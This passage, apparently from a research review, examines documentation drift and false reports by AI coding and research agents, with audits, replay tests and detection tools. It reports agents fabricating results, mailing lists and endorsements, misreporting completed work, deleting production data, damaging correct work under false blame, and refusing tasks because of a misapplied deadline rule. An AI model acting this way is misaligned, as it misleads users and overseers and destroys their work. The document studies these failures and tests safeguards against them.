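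The spike reflects the audit's closer search rather than a sudden burst of errors. Outside the audit day, the ledger contains only 13 incidents of drift. Yet on 14 October, when the repository was only 11 weeks old, it held at least 56 stale statements, including 11 borderline ones. Most of the drift had therefore gone unnoticed during daily use. This is probably the record's most useful result for anyone who judges a project's documentation by how few complaints it gets.

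The recurrence figures overstate how often failures came back, because a failure could be counted as recurring at any time but as not recurring only after seven days without a repeat. The ledger also omits small mistakes that the author corrected in conversation. The author's expectations could have influenced the counts, since the same person designed the logging policy, wrote most of the fixes and resolved every disagreement between the models.

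### New checks and new forms of staleness

The author fixed 57 of the failures by correcting the document or record directly, 23 with a written rule, and 38 with code, such as a script or an automatic check. Some of the code was lint checks that ran before each commit and rejected it if they found a problem. By the end there were 17 of these checks, covering things like dead links and file sizes.

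Each new check for drift stopped the pattern it covered, and within one to nine days another form appeared:

- On 24 September, the author added a check for files that have to change together.
- The documentation then gave wrong counts of scripts and skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for particular tasks. New checks on 3 October covered those.
- References to retired script names came next, and the author fixed those on 9 October.
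- On 14 October, the author added a reminder that Claude Code sees after editing certain files. The two audits that day found the 38 further stale statements.

Some of these later forms may have been present from the start and become noticeable only after the more obvious ones were gone. Either way, the record resembles the theoretical project in which tests cover only half of the claims.

Some fixes caused new problems. To stop agents from editing outdated copies, the author set a timer that synchronised the laptop and the server every few minutes. The synchronisation set aside and reapplied unsaved work 197 times, sometimes causing conflicts mid-session, until a new check paused it while agents were working. In another case, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file but then repeated it in the change-log entry describing the removal, and the scanner for secrets did not cover that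 entry.

The written rules also grew. AGENTS.md went from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks, and the author then capped its length. The file shrank, but much of the text moved into skills and other rule files. The combined length of all these files rose from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366. A manual clean-up cut it by 32%, but it grew by 27% over the next three weeks. Chakrabarti also found that CLAUDE.md files grew back after large rewrites.

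### What a documentation audit found and missed

The repository's monthly audit gives an agent a fixed prompt and read-only access to the files and the Git history. To measure the audit's recall, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran it on a copy from just before the corrections of 14 October and checked whether it found 47 stale statements that those corrections later fixed. The author also planted 20 errors, each of which contradicted another document, the folder structure or the history, and hid the edits so that Git would not list them as recent changes.

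Three models each ran the audit three times. The table shows the average share of errors that a single run found.

| Model | Real errors (%) | Planted errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.2 | 65.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.1 | 83.3 |

Opus handed its file reading to Haiku subagents, which may explain why it did worse than Sonnet on the real errors, though the author did not test this. False alarms were rare, with eight across all nine runs.

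Every model found far more of the planted errors than of the real ones. A test that used only planted errors would have made the audit look much better than it was, and would have put Opus slightly ahead of Sonnet. The results for real errors are probably also too high, because an earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47 statements in the answer key, which skews the key towards errors that such audits can detect. The nine runs also found nine stale statements missing from the key, and nobody knows how many others remained.

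#### Which kinds of error the audits caught

The planted errors show which kinds were easiest to find. Each of the nine runs had one chance to find each error.

| Kind of planted error | Errors planted | Found, all nine runs together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong schedule for an automatic job | 3 | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| Old name for something renamed | 3 | 25 of 27 (93%) |
| Path to a missing file | 6 | 43 of 54 (80%) |
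| Altered rule | 1 | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Wrong count of items | 4 | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Wrong description of what a script does | 2 | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Outdated deadline | 1 | 3 of 9 (33%) |

Agents did well when a folder listing or a matching table directly contradicted the text, but poorly when they had to work out what a script does. The low figures in the last two rows come from only three planted errors, so the exact rates are unreliable. The result is still discouraging for README files, which contain many descriptions of what scripts do.

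#### Why repeated audits helped so little

Running an imperfect audit several times should help if each run misses different things. Sonnet missed 50.4% of the real errors per run. If its misses had been independent, the share found by at least one of three runs would have been

1 − 0.504³ = 0.87

or about 41 of the 47 errors. The three runs actually found 30, or 63.8%, because they kept missing the same ones.

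These figures would fit a repository in which Sonnet never noticed about 35% of the stale statements and had a 77% chance per run of finding each of the others. Two runs would then find 61%, three would find 64%, and further runs would never bring the total above 65%. This is only a rough fit to two results, but it suggests that a second identical audit finds some more stale statements and a fourth finds almost none.

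Six runs by other models, Haiku and Opus, found another five errors, bringing the total to 35. All nine runs missed the remaining 12. If the runs had missed errors independently, the expected number missed by all nine would have been less than one.

Seven of the 12 missed errors contradicted another current file, three could be seen only in the Git history, and two could be seen in both, so nine could be found without searching old commits. The agents may have missed errors because they didn't read all the relevant files, since Smyth and colleagues found that agents often leave required files unopened. However, the agents would have had to skip the same files every time. It seems at least as likely that they read the conflicting passages and didn't connect them.

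### Replaying past failures

The same study also tested whether old fixes were still needed. For each of five past failures, the author made two copies of the repository, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then made three attempts on each copy at the task that had led to the failure. The table shows how often the failure occurred among the runs that did the task.

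| Past failure | Fix | Without fix | With fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving old skill counts in the documentation | Lint check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden punctuation mark in a letter | Lint check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a Git reset | Command blocker | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
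| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

In the skill-count task, the agent had to add a skill. Without the check, it added the skill every time but left one or two outdated skill counts elsewhere in the documentation. With the check, the first attempt to commit failed, and the error message listed the affected lines and the correct number. The agent then fixed every count.

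If the check did nothing, a difference this clear would still arise by chance about one time in ten. The sequence of events is stronger evidence than the statistics, because the check blocked a faulty commit and the agent then fixed exactly the problem identified in the check's message.

Seven of Sonnet's 30 runs are missing because it refused the task. One of the repository's rules was to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. The agents read the real date from the computer's clock, so deadlines in the old copies looked imminent.

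Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concludes that rules can remain after the failures that prompted them have stopped, while drift continues because it comes from changes to the repository and not from an agent's habits. The claim about drift fits the rest of the evidence, though the replay included only one drift failure. The claim about rules has weaker support. A failure that happened in half of all sessions would still be absent from three runs one time in eight. The original failures also occurred with Claude Opus models and in Antigravity, so Sonnet might never have made those mistakes. For two of the three failures that did not recur, the replay did not test whether the fix was still needed. Sonnet never tried the destructive reset, so the blocker was never triggered, and both copies contained a written ban on the punctuation mark.

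In all six runs on reversed decisions, Sonnet read the newest log entry first, with or without the rule telling it to. A project log with dated entries may therefore be safer to leave uncorrected than a README, where nothing shows which of two conflicting statements is older.

The author repeated two of the tests on older models. Claude Sonnet 5 once used the forbidden punctuation mark, and the lint check caught it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overestimated running times in two of three runs both with and without the written rule. The check worked and the written rule made no difference, but this is weak evidence because there were only three runs per condition.

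The 30 Sonnet 5.5 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total, so other maintainers could easily repeat the exercise on their own projects.

### Two research projects in which the agent caught false reports

A record of two longer tasks gives a better impression of agents' honesty. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was whether changing a language model's internal weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question and could delegate work to subagents. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

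Both papers were clear rejections, but Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the main agent had hidden or misrepresented an experiment. They found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. The main agent caught all five, and none reached the final papers.

Kirgis and colleagues had instructed the main agent to double-check its subagents' work. In OverclaimBench, by contrast, most main agents passed on incomplete reviews without mentioning the gaps. The instruction could explain the difference, although the models and tasks also differed. The five cases don't show that the main agent caught every false report, because the count would omit any that both it and the researchers missed. The study also doesn't give the total number of subagent reports.

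#### Early claims that the agents withdrew

The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In the personality project, the agent planned to report that trained traits carried over to behaviours it had not trained, but dropped this claim after an early test showed no effect. Later, it gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new main claim. In the other project, a repeat on a second model briefly seemed to reverse a negative finding. The agent checked the statistics, found an error and kept the negative result.

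The tabular-data project is a counterexample to the build-up of unsupported claims. Its second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reported a negative finding, as the first had, and did not invent a positive one.

The agents sometimes replaced withdrawn claims with a different kind of unsupported claim. After several detection methods failed, the agent in the tabular-data project argued that no detector using the model's internal workings could do better than existing methods. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Each failed test may have been real and correctly reported, but together they didn't support the conclusion. The agent's own automated review had made nearly the same objection. The agents tended to respond to automated reviews by adding qualifications, and the reviewer of the personality paper found it so "heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

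The same tabular-data paper also described its detector inconsistently. The main text said it used a statistical test, but an appendix described a simple threshold, which the reviewer called a completely different thing. This ordinary desynchronisation remained through at least ten rounds of review and revision. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception and did not trace every number and description to its source, so their favourable finding is consistent with the many mismatches that Lee and colleagues found in other agents' papers.

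#### Forgotten instructions and unsaved code

Over the six days, the agents also lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach but later ignored them. The agent in the personality project planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses partly to compaction.

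A software fault forced the harness to start a new agent session 14 times in one project and five times in the other. Each time, the harness directed the agent back to its files. Starting a new session can also lose information, but the two projects failed in much the same ways. This suggests that the files preserved enough for the agent to continue, though the evidence is weak because there was only one project of each kind.

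One reason may be that the agents kept good records, including a script that reproduced all the results in each paper. Agents don't always do this. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an academic's account of using Claude Code with Claude 4.5 Opus, reports that the agent almost never saved the code behind its data analysis unless asked. Without that code, nobody can check how the agent produced its tables, even if they are correct. When the same author told the agent to remove every regular expression (a text-matching pattern) from a program, it left some in place but reported that it had removed them all.

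### False beliefs that agents acted on repeatedly

In several real incidents, as in the invented weather-converter project, an agent formed a false belief about the state of its work and kept acting on it. These incidents are a biased sample, because people rarely report cases in which an agent corrects a false belief.

#### The lost files

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lost the files of a user, Anuraag Gupta. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 21 July and links to what is said to be Gupta's full record of the session. A commenter in the thread *Another AI fail* quotes the agent's final message, in which it wrote that its command to create a new folder had "likely failed silently". It had then issued a series of commands to move files into that folder and assumed they had worked.

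If this is right, every later command relied on the false, unchecked assumption that the folder existed. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have exposed the problem.

However, this explanation is itself the agent's self-report, and the same commenter doubted it, arguing that moving files into a missing folder produces an error and doesn't delete anything. But moving a single file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name, and another move can then overwrite it. The agent's account could therefore be broadly correct, but its message alone doesn't establish what happened.

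Agents can also be wrong about the damage they have done. In another incident that month, Replit's coding agent deleted the production data of a user, Jason Lemkin. According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*, the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

#### The contact list that never existed

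In AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, several agents pursue long-term goals in public, each with its own computer and memory. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file for the list, and made an empty one with a name ending in "Mailing-List-Export-93".

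All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list's contents, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the agents and the help desk. *Why we need a machine sociology #4* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the AI Village team as saying that the false belief wasted more than eight hours, which fits with four days of work at two hours a day.

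The belief lasted so long partly because it was recorded in several places. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* includes an organiser's message about a closely related belief, that the agents had lost responses to their sign-up form. The organiser suspected that one agent had hallucinated this and that "you all recorded it to your memory". Correcting the agents in the group chat would not have deleted those notes. The agents could also have taken the empty file as evidence that a full one had once existed.

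These were 2025 models, and o3 invented things unusually often even for this group. Copying an unchecked statement into several memories is the part of the case that could easily apply to newer agents.

#### How a rejection became an endorsement

In a later AI Village case, a claim became more false as agents repeated it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Several Claude agents then emailed charities to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and two of its representatives separately turned the tool down.

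Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer International had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, the agents wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, and then that the charity had adopted it. Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of an endorsement, so it had the correct information each time it wrote an email. The STALE experiments on outdated memories found a similar problem.

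The same agents also made false claims without starting from a shared one. When they promoted a puzzle game, most of them began with accurate emails but started inventing users and testimonials after about five to ten. Tekofsky chose striking examples and did not count true and false statements, so the case can't show how often agents make false claims. Agents also have more reason to exaggerate in promotional emails than in a README, though a project summary written to impress readers might have a similar effect.

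#### An impersonation that did not happen

*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the outside observer floomf2653, uses AI Village's recordings to reconstruct a case from August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 owed play money on a prediction market, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed on a request that it send all its money to the creditor. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told two of the users involved but not a third, who also needed the correction.

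The next day, Opus 4.5 reread its conversation with the third user and found a message that contradicted what it now believed. It did not remember sending the message and concluded that someone had impersonated it. Another agent, GLM-5.2, had been recording users' messages as a coordinated pressure campaign, and it accepted the supposed impersonation as another part of that campaign. Three agents then included the impersonation claim in a draft public post.

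The old message was accurate when Opus 4.5 sent it. It became misleading only because the agent updated two of the three conversations, much as a maintainer might correct a figure in the README and the summary but forget the user guide. More unusually, the agent then treated the uncorrected copy as evidence of an attack, because its notes contained a story that explained the mismatch that way. The messages' timestamps make the order of events easier to check than this explanation, since another observer might interpret the agents' recorded reasoning differently.

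## Tests of ways to find and repair inconsistencies

In the six-week case record, a check that ran before each commit got an agent to fix every outdated count, while audits of the whole repository missed at least half of the stale statements. Much of the difference comes from what each method had to check. A program can count files exactly, but checking a sentence about what a script does requires interpretation, and checking a reported result may require rerunning the experiment.

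### Facts that a program can compute

A pre-commit check is a program that Git runs whenever someone tries to commit. If the program reports an error, Git rejects the commit. For documentation, the program might check that every file path in the README exists, or that the stated number of scripts matches the number in the folder. These checks take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they catch only the kinds of error that someone has written a rule for.

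Examples in a README can also serve as tests. Suppose the weather converter's README shows a command for converting a small file and the expected output. A test script can copy the command from the README, run it in a fresh copy of the project and compare the result with the expected output. If an agent later renames one of the command's options, the test fails and shows which example is outdated, but it doesn't check the prose around the example.

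These checks also have to confirm that they checked something. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, the stale pyflow command could report success without running any tests. A safer check would require at least one completed test. *PaperAnchor* describes similar problems with an automatic check of numbers in papers. The check appeared to pass when it did nothing because it had run out of time, when it looked in the wrong place because the agent had changed folders, and when it missed edits that the agent made through the shell.

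Benchmark figures are harder to check. After the second session in the weather-converter example, a program that compared the README with the result file would find 1.8 in both and report no error. It would also have to compare the current code with the benchmarked version and flag the figure if they differed. Even then, only a new benchmark run could show whether the figure was wrong.

#### Turning instructions into checks

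*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) extended this approach to instruction files by using language models to turn each instruction into a small program. For example, the instruction file for the editor Visual Studio Code forbids the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov puts a wrapper around `npm` that blocks the command and prints the rule when an agent tries to run it. Other programs look for forbidden patterns in the code or for files in the wrong folder. If a rule requires judgement, a language model reviews the change, but it can only issue a warning.

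Sharma tested this on 300 issues from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The old versions of the projects had no instruction files, so a model wrote them from the existing developer documentation and settings. Of the agent's final changes, 67.0% broke none of the rules when it had only the instruction file, and 88.3% when it also received up to five rounds of feedback from the checks.

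Part of the rise follows from the method, because the same checks gave the feedback and decided whether the agent had complied. The checks were also sometimes wrong. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and agreed with 82.8%. The feedback didn't seem to hurt the agent's main work, since the share of issues it resolved rose from 53.0% to 57.3%. The average time per task increased by 29%, from 328 to 422 seconds.

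ContextCov makes an agent obey the instruction file, which helps only if the file is right. If the file contained a stale convention like those Xu and Wu tested, ContextCov would enforce it. Sharma suggests that an agent whose action is wrongly blocked could propose a correction to the file. Sharma's experiment didn't test this, and in the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, no agent that ran into a stale line proposed a correction.

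### Prose about code

The most detailed test on ordinary documentation comes from Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*. Their system examines each commit for documentation errors that it has just introduced, including errors in files that the commit did not touch. It works in five steps:

1. A filter keeps every commit that changes documentation. For the rest, a language model reads the changed code and drops commits that are unlikely to affect any document.
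2. An agent searches the repository for statements that contradict the code, the settings or another document.
3. A second agent compares the documentation with outside facts, such as whether a link works or which options another program offers.
4. A language model judges the resulting alerts. It removes duplicates, speculation and problems that existed before the commit.
5. Another agent writes a small correction.

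In one case, a Linux commit renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, but a guide still gave the old name. The guide also used `mmap()` correctly for a different operation, so replacing every occurrence would have introduced an error. READU changed only the field name, and the Linux maintainers accepted the correction.

#### How much it found

Baek and colleagues ran READU on 6,000 commits, 1,000 from each of six large projects, including Linux, React and TensorFlow. They compared it with five other methods. Every method that needed a language model used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is cheap and open-weight.

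| Method | Real errors | False alarms | Precision | Cost per commit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| READU | 244 | 81 | 75% | $0.0066 |
| Codex Review | 64 | 38 | 63% | $0.0073 |
| Mini-SWE-agent | 63 | 45 | 58% | $0.0010 |
| Single model call | 29 | 18 | 62% | $0.0102 |
| README-Auto-Update | 7 | 29 | 19% | $0.0002 |
| DOCER (text matching) | 0 | 3 | 0% | No model used |

At these prices, READU's search of all 6,000 commits cost about $40, or roughly 16 cents per real error. The search took an average of 47 seconds per commit.

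The researchers did not measure READU's recall, but the comparison puts an upper limit on it. Codex Review found 44 errors that the other two agent-based methods missed, and Mini-SWE-agent found another 34 that the other two missed. READU therefore missed at least 78 errors, so its recall was at most about 76%. Some of the missed errors were only typos or formatting faults.

The 34 inconsistencies that only Mini-SWE-agent found also support the use of executable examples. Twenty-two of them were invalid instructions, which it could often detect by running the documented commands. READU relied more on comparing text with code.

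README-Auto-Update did badly partly because it reads only a project's main README, while 228 of READU's 244 errors were in other documents. The method comes from *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026). Scoring such tools against the edits that developers actually made penalizes them for ignoring cosmetic edits and for finding necessary ones that the developers forgot. In one group of cases from that study, 21.5% were necessary updates that developers had overlooked.

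#### False alarms and bad repairs

Of READU's 81 false alarms, 32 pointed to a plausible mismatch, but one that was older than the commit. If all 32 were real errors, 85% of READU's alerts would point to something worth fixing. Another 18 false alarms came from misinterpreting the code or the purpose of the change, and 14 came from treating a deliberately partial list as complete. Precision also varied between projects, and on React 11 of the 14 alerts were false.

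READU's corrections were right for 217 of the 244 real errors (89%). The researchers could not tell whether another 11 were correct. The other 16 failed. Five corrections were incomplete, five changed the wrong thing, and two removed or weakened useful documentation. In the remaining four cases, READU produced no usable correction.

That success rate covers only real errors. In everyday use, the repair agent would also receive false alarms, and the study doesn't report how the agent would handle them. Only 217 of all 325 alerts, or about two-thirds, led to a correct repair, so a person should still read each correction before accepting it.

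Baek and colleagues also reported 66 errors to the projects. Maintainers confirmed 44, and the other 22 reports, to AutoGPT, Ollama and React, had received no reply by the time of the paper. Maintainers had fixed 26 of the confirmed errors by then. This is good evidence that developers care about such errors, though the 66 included some from an earlier run and were not a random sample.

### Reported results

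Checking a result requires the data behind it. The claim-to-evidence checker described earlier searches for a stored value that matches the number in a paper. PaperAnchor avoids this search by having the agent report how it calculated the number.

#### Recomputing each number

For every number that the agent adds or changes, it also writes a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the value from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe after the edit. The number passes if

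|recipe value − printed value| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

where *d* is the number of decimal places. In one session, a paper gave an improvement of 0.80, but the recipe returned 0.749682. With two decimal places, the difference could be at most 0.005, so the number failed. The agent changed it to 0.75.

The recipe must also read at least one data file the agent has not changed during the session. It can't rely on written notes, contain the printed number or do its own rounding. These rules prevent an agent from justifying a number with its own earlier text.

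The main experiment compared ways of using the check. A Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent revised 24 papers containing 138 planted errors, with at most six in each paper.

| How the check ran | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Agent could run it if it wanted | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 audit at the end | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 for the auditor |
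| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of failing edits | 0 | 19.9 |
| Program inserted the number from the recipe | 0 | 7.8 |

Making the check available barely helped, but when it ran automatically, no planted errors remained. A message worked as well as a refusal and took less than half as many turns. It also worked when the instructions told the agent to keep the paper's results favourable. Other models may need less prompting. With the check optional, Opus 5.5 left no planted errors and Haiku 5.5 left about one in seven, but the study didn't test either model without a check.

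All the planted errors were in numbers that already had a correct recipe, which made them easy to catch. A harder test used 300 numbers that agents had written. People recalculated 122 of these, including all the suspicious ones, and found 16 errors. The recipe check caught 14 of them and raised 27 false alarms, a precision of 34%. For both errors it missed, the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. For example, one recipe counted 14 data series when only 12 were distinct.

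Such low precision would be a serious problem if agents obeyed every alarm, but PaperAnchor's message tells the agent to check first that the recipe calculates the right thing. In the main experiment, its automatic messages never led the agent to replace a correct number with a wrong one. The end-of-session Opus audit led to 14 such errors, 13 of them from a single dispute about how many models to count.

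Running the recipes took about a second or less for six of the eight projects in the experiment, and about 10 and 80 seconds for the other two. A less obvious drawback was that agents wrote less when they had to explain each new number. They added 10 to 13 new numbers per paper, compared with about 31 without the recipe requirement.

#### Comparing papers with their repositories

Even when a paper's calculations are correct, the experiment may differ from the one the paper describes. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Beyond the Text* with a system called ReAgent. It extracts each claim's method, data, settings and result, looks for the corresponding code, and reruns the experiment where possible. It is allowed to fix small problems like a wrong file path, but not to change the method.

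The researchers began with 188 repositories produced by AutoSOTA, an automated research system. They set aside 92 as unverifiable because 79 lacked data or trained models, 10 lacked code and three had no report. These exclusions are not evidence that the repositories contained false claims. Missing records are common in this field. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in their survey *Autonomous Research Agents* that 83% of 24 research systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a run.

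A manual audit found that 28 of the 96 remaining repositories had code that conflicted with the report in at least one way. ReAgent, using GPT-5.4, detected 23 of these, a recall of 82%. Its accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged 16 repositories, so its precision was 59%. Codex, using the same model and materials, had a recall of 68% and a precision of about 29%.

The reported results could be reproduced in 33 repositories, but in eight of those the code didn't match the description. Rerunning the experiments would not have revealed any of these eight mismatches. ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code, which strongly supports using both checks.

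A failed rerun can also be ambiguous. In one project, ReAgent obtained an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent couldn't run the full process. It labelled the claim "blocked" because the missing model, rather than a false report, could explain the difference.

ReAgent was right about both the code and the rerun in 71% of repositories, compared with 35% for Codex. The study doesn't report costs, but rerunning machine-learning experiments will often cost much more than rerunning PaperAnchor's recipes.

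#### Blocking claims until evidence exists

Auditors would face fewer unverifiable claims if agents had to save the evidence first. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes two automatic gates that require this. Before an experiment, the agent must list the files and measurements that will count as evidence, along with an identifier for the run. Afterwards, a program looks up that run in MLflow, software for recording experiments. The agent can report success only if the run finished and the required files exist. The program also checks measurements if the plan requires them.

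The test used eight short machine-learning tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could not verify any of the claims. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the system blocked one. Total running time rose from 24 to 26 minutes.

The experiment doesn't show the fall in hallucination from 100% to zero that Chen describes. The agent without gates did not have to record its runs in MLflow, so some of its eight claims may have been true but unverifiable. Each system also attempted each task only once, with a model that was already old by the end of 2025.

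The evidence that both gates are needed is even weaker. Chen also tested the second gate alone and reports a hallucination rate of 25%, because two tasks failed verification. But the gate had caught those two claims, so they would not have reached the final report. The measured benefit of the first gate was that it prevented wasted runs. It also blocked a task because the agent's plan contained a placeholder, although that task had passed with only the second gate in use. The paper gives the number of tasks verified with the second gate alone as five in one table and six in another.

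EviBound can confirm that a result file exists, but it doesn't compare the final sentence with that file, so an agent could pass both gates and then copy the wrong number into the conclusion. PaperAnchor addresses that mistake more directly, and XCIENTIST goes further by also linking claims to earlier research and the experiment's design.

### Review by another agent

A reviewer in a new session doesn't have the writer's reasoning in its context, so it may notice things the writer took for granted. But if it reads the same incomplete files, it can repeat the writer's mistakes. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing agents often see only the writer's evidence, so they check whether a report is consistent with itself. If the writer ran the wrong experiment but described it accurately, such a review could miss the error.

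Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Evidence*, tested separate reviewers on agents that adapt recommendation algorithms from research papers. One reviewer looked for conflicts with the available evidence. The other first listed what the next step would need, and this list was then compared with the writer's work. The writer then made corrections. The writer and both reviewers used GLM-5.2 in separate contexts.

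The reviews raised the completeness of the code from 92% to 97%, and the share that recorded the required measurements from 67% to 100%. Agreement between the code and the proposed method rose only from 50% to 52%, so the reviews did almost nothing to correct code that implemented the wrong thing. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the writer and reviewers may have shared blind spots because they used the same model.

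Reviewers can also notice an error without giving it much weight. In the PaperAnchor study, three Claude models reviewed papers in which five numbers contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the errors lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. An agent that revises a paper until its score stops rising could easily leave the errors in, so the reviewer's specific objections are more useful than the overall score.

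Sharma reports that review by another model was harmful. When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the agent's changes, 50.3% complied with the instruction file, compared with 67.0% without a review. But the paper gives the same result, 151 of 300, and the same average number of violations for the reviewer's own verdicts on those changes. The 50.3% may therefore come from the reviewer's verdicts rather than the automatic checks, in which case the two percentages are not comparable. By the reviewer's standard, about 29% of the unreviewed changes complied.

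Fresh sessions also missed many of the 47 known stale statements in the audit test. A fresh session can help, but a reviewer's report of no problems is weak evidence that none exist.

### When the reported error does not exist

A false alarm does no damage if the agent checks it and leaves the work alone. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether agents do this. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent starts with correct work, either finished in an earlier session or completed and verified in the current one. The agent then sees a message or file that contains a false claim that this work caused a problem. The workspace contains evidence in favour of the work, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter. The safest response is to leave the work unchanged and ask for more information.

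In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for a fault. No replacement certificate is available, and removing the setting would disable secure connections. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised this and removed the setting anyway. The researchers measured the damage by simulating later events. In this task, they simulated 60 connections to the site, and all of them failed.

In Claude Code, the 14 models damaged correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% and GPT-5.6-Sol in 48.2%. The stronger models often found the evidence supporting the work and then acted against it, so telling an agent to look at the evidence may not be enough to prevent this.

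Agents used the supporting evidence less often for new work that they had just verified than for inherited work. Average damage was still about one percentage point lower for new work, because the four weakest models damaged it much less. The ten stronger models generally did worse on new work than on inherited work. False blame was especially effective when it appeared in project files such as AGENTS.md, where the agent accepted the blame and made a harmful change in 39.7% of runs.

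Mao and colleagues then tested three safeguards with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without any safeguard, the two models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule that required new evidence before reversing verified work reduced the rate to 13.2%. A harness that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action reduced it to 11.9%. A second harness, which stepped in only when the agent seemed to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence, reduced it the most, to 10.8%.

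These safeguards could also prevent necessary repairs. Every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that rejected all criticism would have scored perfectly. The study did not measure how often the safeguards make an agent refuse a justified correction.

The damage rates probably overstate the risk from a good documentation audit. READU's alerts identify both the questionable statement and the fact that contradicts it, so an agent can check them. The experiment is more like giving an agent a vague complaint that a benchmark figure is wrong when the agent can't access the machine that produced the figure.

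### What an audit leaves behind

Suppose a project's documentation contains 200 statements, 40 of them stale, and an audit has 50% recall and 95% precision. The recall gives the number of stale statements it finds:

0.50 × 40 = 20

The precision gives the total number of findings:

20 / 0.95 ≈ 21

Only one of the 21 findings is therefore wrong, but 20 of the 179 statements that the audit did not flag (about 11%) are still stale. If the agent corrects the 20 real errors it found and also "corrects" the false alarm, the documentation ends up with 21 false statements, 20 that the audit missed and one that the agent introduced.

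Running the same audit again would probably find far fewer than ten of the remaining errors. If its runs overlapped as much as Sonnet's did in the case record, the second run would find about four. With one more false alarm, precision would fall to 80% because fewer detectable errors were left, even though the auditor was just as careful.

Over time, the errors that the audit can't detect matter most. Suppose ten more statements become stale each month, and the audit misses 35% of them however often it runs. Those alone would add 42 stale statements in a year, more than the project had at the start. A different kind of check, such as running the documented commands, would help more than repeating the same audit every month.

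### From finding an error to repairing the project

Correctly identifying an inconsistency is only the first step in repairing it. In the weather-converter example, someone would also have to correct every copy of the speed claim and restore the code that an agent deleted because of it. Most studies measured only the early steps of this process.

| Study | Detecting the error | Correcting it | Correcting every copy | Undoing decisions |
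| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma | Yes | Yes, in code | No | No |
| Baek and colleagues | Precision only | Yes | Not separately | No |
| *PaperAnchor* | Yes | Yes | Not separately | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Chen | Missing evidence only | Not separately | No | No |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Not separately | Yes | No | No |
| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 47-item audit | Yes | No | No | No |

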